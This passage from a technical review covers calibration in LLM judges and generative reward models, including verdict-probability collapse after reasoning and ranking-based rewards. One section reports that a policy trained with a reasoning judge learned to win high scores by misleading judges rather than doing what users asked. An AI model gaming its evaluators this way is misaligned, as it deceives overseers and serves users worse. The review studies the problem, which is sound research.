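Many comparisons involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that response A contains a bug. If the bug is there, 98% of people would prefer B, and if not, they would split evenly. The probability for B should be 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.93. Once the judge has written in its rationale that there is a bug, it will probably give B a value near 1 at the verdict token, which leaves out the chance that the judge is mistaken and the people who would prefer A anyway.

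### Token probabilities on questions with known answers

Studies of exam questions show that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. *Multiple Choice Questions* compared direct and reasoned answers from seven models on more than 15,000 questions. With reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for five of the seven. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.13 to 0.11.

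GPT-4o's calibration improved because it got more questions right. On questions where reasoning didn't change its answer, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.09, and all the other models became worse calibrated too. Reasoning thus made the models overconfident in answers they would have given anyway, but a capable model could make up for this by correcting enough wrong answers.

Newer judges can give even more extreme probabilities. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a yes-or-no verdict on whether a source supported a summary or claim. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. These probabilities were also nearly useless for finding mistakes. A correct verdict had a higher probability than a wrong one 52% and 51% of the time on two of the datasets, and 37% of the time on the third, where wrong verdicts tended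 to get the higher probabilities.

On the company's own checks of job-related text, the same measure ranged from 60% to 99.5%, so verdict probabilities can still be informative after an analysis. Qi and colleagues did not run the judge without an analysis, so they cannot rule out that the fixed JSON format of its answers contributed to the near-certainty.

### Confidence that a model states in words

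The confidence a model states in writing, called verbalized confidence, can behave differently from the probability of the verdict token. In Yoon and colleagues' study, reasoning models usually stated better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models. On trivia questions, one reasoning model was about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart (73% and 72%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 instead of 0.13. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the confidence bins around 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model used a wider range.

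Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploring alternatives and backtracking, because calibration became significantly worse when they removed these steps from the reasoning. A short explanation of why one response is better contains little exploration or backtracking. The published figures for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for another model, QwQ. This looks like a copying error and puts a few of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

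In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) conclude the opposite, that more reasoning can make stated confidence less reliable. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions at four levels of reasoning. They report an ECE of 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little, 0.050 with a medium amount and 0.015 with the most.

These numbers can't be right, because ECE averages absolute gaps and so can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath report overall gaps of 0.49 without reasoning and about 0.25 with heavy reasoning, many times their ECE values. If the gaps are correct, heavy reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. But the study is weak evidence either way, since only 42% of responses were usable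 and uncertain answers may have been unusable more often.

The same inequality helps interpret a larger study, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models compared 350 pairs of responses, each with one objectively correct response. Qwen3-235B was right on 77% of pairs, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12. GPT-4o was right on 50% and had an ECE of 0.39. If both were overconfident at every level, each model's average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 89% for both. Qwen3 would then be better calibrated only because it was right more often. GPT-4o's token probabilities were less well calibrated than its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.45.

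None of these tests involved questions that divide people. In Xu's fact-checking experiments, a panel of judges considered the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel could have answered that the evidence conflicted, but it judged the claim refuted, with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

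Ni and colleagues asked models directly what share of annotators would choose each option. In one test, they used 200 comparisons of chatbot responses where at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority. Ordinary chat models missed the true share by 0.27 on average when they answered immediately and by 0.20 when they reasoned first. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with verifiable answers missed it by 0.24. Adding five solved examples to the prompt removed nearly all of these differences.

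Reasoning can therefore improve a model's estimate of disagreement, but the estimates were still poor. Because of how the researchers selected the pairs, always answering 50% would have been off by at most 0.17. They also read a sample of items on hate speech and emotion, and found that the models trained on verifiable answers usually assumed everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, while the ordinary models considered how people's backgrounds might lead them to different answers.

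## What happens when generative reward models reason before scoring?

In most of the pipelines described so far, a judge labels pairs of responses and a separate reward model learns from the labels. A generative reward model can do both jobs. It is a language model trained to judge responses by writing text, often a rationale followed by a verdict, and its output can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. These models tend to rank responses more accurately than conventional reward models, but lose most of that advantage when the verdict probability becomes the reward. One likely cause is that this probability collapses after reasoning. Rewards that count how many comparisons a response wins have worked better.

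Collapse can do more harm here than in preference labels, because a reward model trained on them averages over many similar pairs. When a generative reward model scores the policy's responses directly, a probability of 0.99 goes into the next update without smoothing.

### How training produces certainty

The simplest generative reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts one token, "A" or "B". Its training loss is -ln P(l|x), where x is the prompt with both responses and l is the annotator's choice. This loss favors probabilities that match how often annotators choose each response. If they choose A 70% of the time across many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7.

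Models that reason first also learn to write the rationale r. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, give the loss as

-[ln P(r|x) + ln P(l|x,r)]

The rationales in the training data support the label that follows them, and some end with the label itself. The second term is therefore lowest when the model gives that label a probability near 1, so the loss directly trains the model to be nearly certain after the rationale. The 70/30 split affects only the first term, where it sets the share of rationales the model writes for each side.

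Human-written rationales are scarce, so Wang, Mu and colleagues used about 40,500 of them to train a second model to justify a given label. This model wrote rationales for a million labeled pairs, and the reward model learned from these. In each of three further rounds, the reward model labeled 500,000 new pairs and the second model justified its choices. By design, these rationales are always written after the labels. The researchers also discarded labels whose probability fell below a threshold. If the probabilities have collapsed, this filter removes few labels, and those probably include some of the closest comparisons.

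Reinforcement learning can go further and remove the split between rationales as well. Suppose a judge receives 1 for the annotator's verdict and 0 for the other, and writes a rationale for A with probability t. If 70% of annotators choose A, its expected reward is

0.7t + 0.3(1 - t) = 0.3 + 0.4t

If 70% of annotators prefer response A, a judge that argues for A 70% of the time matches a randomly chosen annotator's label 58% of the time, while a judge that always argues for A matches it 70% of the time. Training that rewards these matches therefore pushes the judge's probability for A, averaged over rationales, towards 1, and sampling more rationales can't recover the annotators' split. The Brier-score reward in *Judging with Confidence* avoids this problem.

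A reward for the verdict alone also ignores the quality of the argument. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each rationale on whether its claims were sound, covered the important issues and supported the verdict. When all the sampled verdicts on a pair were right, the judge learned to prefer the rationale with the higher score. A Qwen3-8B judge trained this way reached 76.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between responses, compared with 73.5% when trained on verdicts alone.

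This method might make collapse worse on close pairs. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and favors A by 0.5, while accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and favors B by 0.25. The support for A is 0.6 × 0.5 - 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20, on a scale from -1 to 1. A rationale that rates A higher on both criteria gets more support, and so a higher score if the two rationales do equally well on the other checks. The soundness check should catch obvious exaggeration, but on matters of taste there may be nothing to check the claim against.

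### How developers read a score from the text

Early designs differed in where the score came from. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used the probability of a designated token. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan and colleagues, 2024) had the model write a rationale and then pick the better response. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner and colleagues, 2024) had the model write a critique first but kept the conventional numerical output, so there was no distribution over verdict tokens to collapse.

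DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model that writes principles and critiques and combines several samples by voting, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) summarize in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. GRAM, a 2025 model, instead omits the rationale and uses the probability of an immediate verdict.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained judges to grade a single response from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, they used the probability-weighted mean of the digits instead of the most likely digit. However, if the rationale clearly favors one grade, that mean will probably be close to a whole number.

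Written scores can also bunch at the ends of the scale. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges assess descriptions of a simulated landing craft. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs built from its scores were ties. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs were ties. The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring.

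As with other judges, the clearest gains from reasoning are in mathematics and code. Wang, Mu and colleagues list RM-Bench results for a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained to reason before judging. It scored 91.8% on mathematics, 74.1% on code and 74.2% on chat. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a conventional reward model of similar size, scored 59.2%, 56.6% and 71.8%. The models also differ in base model and training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

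The same caution applies to GRAM-R². Built on Llama-3.1-8B, it beat a conventional reward model by 10.1 points on RM-Bench and a simpler generative one by 6.9. But its training also included 1.5 million unlabeled pairs and a large set of synthetic rationales, which could account for much of the gain.

### What collapse does to a group of responses

Many developers train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to one prompt, each response gets a reward, and the algorithm calculates

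advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A generative reward model can supply the rewards by comparing each response with a reference response from the same policy. The reward is then the probability that the new response is better.

Here are three groups of four responses:

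| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 |
| 0.9996, 0.9994, 0.9992, 0.9990 | 1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34 |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34 |

In the first group, three responses beat the reference and get the same advantage, even if one of them is far better than the other two. The policy learns to avoid the fourth response, but it doesn't learn which of the first three to imitate.

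The second group has the opposite problem. Its rewards differ by steps of 0.0002, which are probably meaningless, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages as the third group's steps of 0.20. A chance difference in the rationale's wording can then affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to write a rationale before grading a single response. Most of its probabilities were extreme, with 42.3% between 0 and 0.1 and 46.0% between 0.9 and 1. The other 11.7%, or about one response in a group of eight, fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

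Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose one of these so that their calibrated rewards would keep their scale. With this version, the advantages in the second group above would be at most 0.0003 and would hardly affect the policy, but the first three responses in the first group would still be tied.

### Rewards built from rankings

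Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a conventional and a generative reward model on the same preferences, both from Llama-3.2-3B. The generative model was much better at ranking responses. When its verdict probability served as the reward, however, the resulting policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, against 30.5% for the policy trained with the conventional model. (The generative model had also learned from human-written rationales, so its better ranking may owe something to the extra information.)

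The researchers give two reasons for the lost advantage. The probabilities collapse when the model reasons first, and they reflect the model's confidence in its verdict, which may not match the strength of people's preferences. Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), ignores the probabilities and counts wins. It has two versions:

- In self-competitive ranking, the model compares every response in the group with every other one. The reward is 0.1 for each win.
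- In anchor-guided ranking, the model compares each response with a fixed set of responses, called anchors, that a reference policy wrote before training. The reward is again 0.1 for each win.

Suppose the four responses in the first group above actually differ in quality and the model compares them correctly. They win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34. Each verdict is still all or nothing, but now the best response gets a higher reward than the second best.

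The model's verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When the model votes several times on each pair, self-competitive ranking resolves these cycles. It settles the pairs with the most lopsided votes first, then discards any later verdict that contradicts the order so far. Leaving this step out lowered AlpacaEval2 results by 0.6 points with the 3B reward model and 1.9 points with the 8B one.

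### How much did the policies improve?

In the main experiments, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B, the groups contained eight responses and there were eight anchors. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models, for a policy that itself reasons before answering:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
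| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability after a rationale | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no rationale | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The first two benchmarks measure how often another model prefers the policy's response to GPT-4's. WildBench gives a score out of 100, and MATH-500 measures the share of math problems the policy solves.

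The headline gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, but the 35.8% baseline uses a reward model that reasons and the 8.0% baseline uses one that doesn't. The reasoning baseline scores 7.8% on ArenaHardV2. The best results also use eight votes per comparison. With a single verdict, anchors raise the reasoning baseline from 35.8% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval2 and from 7.8% to 11.0% on ArenaHardV2, so most of the improvement does not depend on voting.

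ArenaHardV2 has only 500 prompts, so a win rate of 9% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and no single result there is decisive. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues report 30 combinations of benchmark, policy and reward model, including some with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. Single-vote anchor rewards beat both kinds of probability reward in all 30, and rewards based on single-vote wins within the group beat both in 29.

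The effect of reasoning on the probability reward is less clear. When the reward model wrote a rationale, the policy did better in 13 of the same 30 combinations, worse in 16 and the same in one. Reasoning helped in 8 of the 10 combinations with Qwen2.5-7B but only 5 of the 20 with Llama-3.1-8B. If collapse cancels out the benefit of more accurate verdicts, the extent varies between policies.

### Why repeating the question did not help as much

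The ranking methods require many more verdicts from the reward model, so their advantage might come only from extra computation. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the probability method the same number of queries. With 3B reward models, a majority vote over the repeated queries reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, and averaging their probabilities reached 30.1%. Ranking by wins within the group reached 36.4%, and ranking by wins against anchors reached 35.8%.

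Averaging over repeated queries surprisingly scores below the 31.4% from a single query, although it should reveal any disagreement between rationales. The average measures how stable the verdict is against one reference, and if nearly all the rationales favor the same side, it stays near 0 or 1. Comparing the response with eight different references measures how good it is. This can separate two responses that both easily beat the single reference, because the better one may win seven comparisons and the other only four.

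More votes and more anchors improved results, with diminishing returns. Results levelled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors, perhaps because many anchors were nearly alike.

In the main experiments, using anchors required more comparisons than ranking within the group. A group of eight responses contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons. For a group of m responses, anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than (m - 1)/2 of them, which means three or fewer for a group of eight. Training with anchors still took less time than ranking within the group, at 10.6 hours compared with 13.2, and about as long as training with the probability reward, which took 10.5 hours. Using eight votes per comparison added 1.2 hours to training with anchors.

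### Do rankings preserve the size of a difference?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that both of their methods achieve their goal of making reward gaps proportional to gaps in quality. This is doubtful for ranking within the group. If the verdicts are consistent, the responses in a group of eight always win 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 comparisons, so the top two differ by one win whether they are almost identical or far apart in quality. Eight equally good responses would still get the full range of rewards.

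Anchors are better in this respect because the gaps between rewards don't have to be the same in every group. Two responses of similar quality will usually beat about the same number of anchors, while a much better response can beat several more. If every response in a group beats the same number, all the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. The gaps are still only a rough measure of quality, since they depend on which anchors happen to lie between the two responses. This flexibility in the gaps may be one reason anchors produced better results than ranking within the group in most of the single-vote comparisons.

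A response that beats six of eight anchors has a win rate of 0.75 against those anchors, according to this judge. That doesn't mean 75% of people would prefer it to any particular response, because neither kind of reward is a probability of human preference.

### What reasoning judges do to a policy

The RRC experiments keep the judge's training data fixed and change how the reward is read. Liu and colleagues instead compared judges that reason with judges that don't. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored responses to create training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, and later scored the policies trained with those judges.

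The judges without reasoning learned to predict gpt-oss-120b's score at once. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of

1 - (predicted score - true score)² / 81

The second stage mainly fixed malformed output, which fell from 5–10% of judgments to under 1%. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

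The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the policies reach high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | no |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | no |
| 4B, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | yes |
| 8B, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | yes |
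| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | no |

Almost all the policies eventually got close to the top score from the judge that trained them. When the judge did not reason, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policy fell as training went on, a sign that the policy was exploiting its judge. Using a larger judge only delayed the decline. When the judge had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policy kept rising.

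Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict this outcome. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than either successful judge did, but the policies trained with it failed. In Google's summarization experiment, the less accurate reward model also produced the better policy.

Liu and colleagues read responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to get high scores by misleading judges instead of doing what the user asked. They inspected more than 100 responses, all of which used the same strategy, and several changes to the judge's instructions failed to stop it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

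The failure of the judge trained only with reinforcement learning suggests that a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also learn its blind spots, so that a policy that exploits one judge will also exploit the other. The rising scores would then reflect mistakes the two judges share as well as good judgments. Liu and colleagues did not test the policies with human evaluators.

The researchers also varied the length of reasoning, training 8B judges on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Agreement rose with length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and exploitation was worst in the policies trained with the 43-token judge. Lee and colleagues' rationales averaged 61 tokens, closest to the shortest setting, so the results for long reasoning may not apply to them.

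This experiment can't show whether collapse affected the policies, because the researchers always used the probability-weighted score for judges that graded single responses. They also ran a smaller test with judges that compare pairs, in which a response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat, much as in self-competitive ranking. The pattern was the same, and the policy trained with a reasoning judge again learned to mislead evaluators. A reward based on rankings can therefore restore the order of responses without making the judge harder to fool. Training with pairwise comparisons also took about six times as long as with single scores.

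These findings call for caution about the RRC results, since language models scored the policies on AlpacaEval2, ArenaHardV2 and WildBench. MATH-500 is safer evidence because it has an answer key. Accuracy there rose from 41.2% with the reasoning probability reward to 47.8% with anchors. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the same change raised accuracy from 51.4% to 55.4%. The policy had already scored 55.4% before reinforcement learning, so the anchors only prevented the drop that the probability reward had caused.

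### What AI developers use now

Several developers of large open-weight models now use such judges, though their reports give few details. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models, for tasks whose results are hard to verify, with a generative reward model guided by written criteria, or rubrics. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities.

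DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small set of human annotations. In its description of the method, DeepSeek gives no measurements to support either claim and does not specify whether the score is a token probability, a vote or a written number. A model that serves as both policy and judge may also give high scores to its own bad responses, because it may miss the same flaws when judging as when writing.

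Moonshot AI's Kimi models rely on comparisons between responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the reward for Kimi K2 (2025) as a self-critique that compares pairs of responses against rubrics. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for which an agentic judge writes a rubric, then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A tournament, like RRC, uses only the winner of each comparison, so it can work even when every verdict probability is near 0 or 1.

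Other developers build rubrics into their training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites GLM-5 as an example, whose developers use criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues for chat and role-playing data. According to the survey, such practices are often only partly documented.

Agnihotri and Kapoor found no calibration results for the judges behind DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3. Calibration matters less for a reward that only counts wins, but without such results, nobody outside these companies can tell whether the judges can identify close comparisons. Kimi K2's developers list better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

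## Can a usable probability be recovered from a judge that reasons?

The most direct way to recover a usable probability is to have the judge write several rationales for the same pair and average the results. Other methods read the probability before the judge writes its rationale, train the judge to write a probability in its answer, or estimate one from its internal activations. All of these can produce labels between 0 and 1, but none guarantees that the labels match the share of people who would prefer each response.

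### Averaging over several rationales

If 70% of the rationales a judge might write favor response A, the share favoring A in a sample of n rationales has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The error is about 0.20 with 5 rationales, 0.11 with 16 and 0.08 with 32.

Averaging the verdict probabilities is hardly more precise than counting the verdicts, because each probability is close to 0 or 1. In the earlier example, where each rationale led to a verdict probability of 0.98 or 0.02, sampling 16 rationales gives a standard error of 0.110 for the average probability and 0.115 for the share of verdicts favoring one response. Counting needs only the text of the verdicts, so it also works with models whose providers withhold log-probabilities.

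A small sample of rationales can still give a poor label. In that example, using one rationale adds 0.194 to the expected Brier score, and averaging n rationales divides this penalty by n. With five rationales the expected score is 0.249, about the same as always answering 0.5. With 16 it falls to 0.222, and more rationales cannot bring it below 0.210.

At Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices, sampling 16 rationales for each order of the two responses would cost about $0.91 per label, more than the $0.67 for a human label. If the provider charged for the shared prompt only once per order, the cost would be about $0.17.

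### Why did averaging lower agreement in one study?

Lee and colleagues tried this on their summary comparisons and found that the judge's agreement with people fell. The temperature in the table controls how randomly the judge picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples each token according to the probabilities it assigns.

| Rationales in each order | Temperature | Agreement with people |
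|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Other researchers found the opposite. Bai and colleagues improved accuracy slightly by using five rationales. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite two studies in which majority voting improved generative verifiers, which reason about whether a solution is correct.

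Lee and colleagues suspect that sampled rationales are worse than the most probable one. In one of their examples, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the judge's rationale at temperature 1.0 was that Summary 2 is better because it names the diagnosis, but only Summary 1 does. However, they found no common pattern in the rationales they read.

Using 4 rationales instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. If random mistakes in single rationales had caused the loss in agreement, using 16 should have canceled out more of them than using 4. Sampling at a higher temperature therefore seems to have changed which summary the judge favored on average.

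The experiment can't show whether averaging itself lowered agreement, because it has no result for a single rationale above temperature 0. If, for example, a single rationale at temperature 1.0 agreed with people on 70% of pairs, averaging 16 would have raised agreement by 2.8 points, and the higher temperature would account for the whole loss.

The kind of task may also matter. Voting picks the better response whenever most rationales do, which is more likely when the judge can check an answer. Bai and colleagues wrote their test questions so that one response was better, and generative verifiers check solutions. Summaries, however, are partly a matter of taste. Li and colleagues found that voting made little difference on general instructions. The Gemma-2-9B judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 79.2% of pairs with 30 rationales, versus 78.9% with one rationale followed by a stated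 confidence.

Training is another possible explanation. The PaLM 2 judge was trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, while Bai and colleagues used an RLHF model for their reasoned verdicts. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model that thinks before answering, and found that with 20 rationales, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 slightly reduced the error on all six RewardBench 2 datasets. High temperatures therefore don't always worsen a judge's reasoning. Nobody has varied the training while holding the task and prompt fixed, but the explanation that best fits these results is that the PaLM 2 judge's rationales got worse as the temperature rose.

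Even if averaging really does reduce accuracy, it could still be worthwhile, because accuracy does not reflect how confident the labels are. Suppose a judge is right on 78% of pairs and always gives its choice a probability of 0.98. Its Brier score is 0.212. A judge that is right on only 72.8% of pairs and always gives its choice a probability of 0.728 has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.198. Lee and colleagues measured only agreement, so their averaged labels could have been better probabilities despite picking the wrong summary more often.

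### Does the average match how people split?

More samples bring the label closer to the judge's own average, which may differ from the split among annotators. Li and colleagues measured the mean squared error of several methods on 1,000 pairs. Their target was the share of ten votes that Gemini 2.5 Flash cast while playing different personas:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 rationales | 0.125 | 0.192 |
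| Share of 30 rationales | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| One rationale, then a stated confidence | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Verdict-token probability | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Verdict-token probability, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Judge trained to state probabilities | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the first two rows give a rough estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited sampling, about 0.120 for Gemma and 0.180 for Qwen. Most of the error therefore comes from the difference between the judge's average and the annotators' split, which sampling more rationales can't remove.

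### Learning how to count votes and ties

Dadkhahi and colleagues correct part of this mismatch with a small set of labeled comparisons. Their judges think first and then answer "A", "B" or "same". The researchers use only the counts of these answers, because the verdict probability after thinking is so close to 0 or 1 that it adds little. The method works as follows:

1. Sample n rationales, half with A shown first and half with B shown first. Count the votes for A, for B and for a tie, and call them a, b and t.
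2. Compute a margin, m = ½ ln((a + 1) / (b + 1)), and a measure of tie votes, k = ln((t + 1) / (n + 1)).
3. Give A a weight of e^(βm), B a weight of e^(-βm) and a tie a weight of e^(η + γk). Dividing each weight by their sum gives three probabilities.
4. Choose the answer with the lowest expected error. Mistaking A for B costs 2, and mistaking either for a tie costs 1.

The researchers fit β, η and γ to the labeled comparisons, typically 50 to 100, using a strictly proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes.

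Suppose 12 rationales give 7 votes for A, 2 for B and 3 for a tie. With the average parameters fitted to Chinese–English translations, the probabilities are 0.63 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.10 for a tie. Counting half of the tie probability towards A gives a soft label of 0.68. With the average parameters for mathematics, the same votes give a tie probability of 0.97, and the label falls to 0.51. The judge rarely called ties on mathematics even though half the pairs were ties, so the fitted model predicts a tie unless the vote is lopsided.

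These are the accuracies for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 rationales. The column for always answering "tie" is the share of ties in each dataset:

| Dataset | Always "tie" | Majority vote | Calibrated counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 18.3% | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 53.3% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 49.8% | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 49.8% | 63.0% | 72.3% |

The calibrated method beat majority voting on all eight datasets. But on factuality it was only 3 points better than always answering "tie". Much of its gain there therefore came from learning how common ties were. The researchers created these ties by pairing two acceptable or two unacceptable responses, and real preference data may contain fewer of them.

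The translation result is stronger evidence, since people had compared those translations. The researchers tested how well the judge and each of eight human raters matched the majority of the other raters. With 2 rationales, the judge matched the majority better than four of the eight raters did, and with 12 it did better than seven.

Twenty labeled comparisons were enough to clearly beat majority voting on the two datasets the researchers highlight, and results changed little with more than about 100. But the labels must come from similar comparisons. Parameters fitted to factuality worked poorly on most other datasets. The share of tie votes for one model also ranged from 12% to 38% depending on how the researchers worded the prompt. The researchers evaluated the final choices and did not train a reward model on the probabilities.

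### Averaging over both orders

Many pipelines already average the verdict probabilities from both orderings of a pair. When the judge writes a rationale first, nearly all the averaged labels are close to 0, 0.5 or 1, as they were for GPT-4o. If the verdict probabilities of Lee and colleagues' largest judge were also close to 0 or 1, its labels were near 0.5 on the 18% of summary pairs where it chose the same position in both orderings.

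In 94% of those cases it preferred the first summary it saw. Chance differences between rationales would favor the first and second positions equally often, so position bias must explain most of the changed verdicts. A label of 0.5 may still contain some information, because position bias can more easily change a verdict when two summaries are close. But the smallest judge preferred the same position, nearly always the second, on more than half of the pairs, and so many pairs are unlikely to have been close.

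When a judge already writes several rationales, splitting them between the two orders takes no extra computation. Dadkhahi and colleagues compared 12 rationales in one order with six in each. Balancing the orders reduced the average error from about 0.58 to 0.55 on English–German translations, and from about 0.53–0.54 to 0.53 on Chinese–English.

Letting the judge declare a tie also helps. On 336 translation pairs that people had rated as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times when it had to pick one. When it could declare a tie, it chose the first 220 times, the second 199 times, and a tie 253 times.

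### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

Another approach is to read the verdict probability before any reasoning. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to name a winner immediately and reconsider only when its confidence was low. They measured confidence by the gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B". On their training data, accuracy rose steadily with this gap.

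The judge keeps its first verdict if the gap is at least 5 (odds of about 148 to 1, or a probability of 0.993). Otherwise it writes a short reflection and a second verdict. In training, the researchers showed it every pair twice, once with "A" and once with "B" as a forced first verdict, so it would learn to correct wrong answers as well as confirm right ones.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
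|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflection when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Reflection every time | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Selective reflection achieved 70% of the average gain from always reflecting while generating less text. The forced first verdicts seem to matter little, since a similar judge trained without them averaged 82.7% when it always reflected.

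However, this design keeps the wrong probabilities for soft labels. Zhu and colleagues use the first probability only when it is at least 0.993, so every label that skips reflection is already almost hard. On close comparisons, where the first probability might be 0.6 or 0.7, they replace it with the probability after reflection, which is probably close to 0 or 1.

A developer who wants soft labels could store both probabilities and use the first as the label when the reflection confirms the first verdict. If the reflection reverses the verdict, the right label is less clear, because the judge may have found a real error or may just have written one of several possible arguments. Zhu and colleagues evaluate accuracy and do not test this approach.

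### Training a judge to state a probability

A judge can avoid the problem by writing a probability, such as "0.7", in its answer. The label is the written number, so it remains usable even if the tokens that spell it have a probability near 1.

Li and colleagues trained judges to end their rationales with a probability, using a reward based on the Brier score. They prove that any random variation in the stated probability lowers the expected reward. An ideal judge would therefore give the same probability after every rationale for the same pair, so one rationale would be enough to obtain it.

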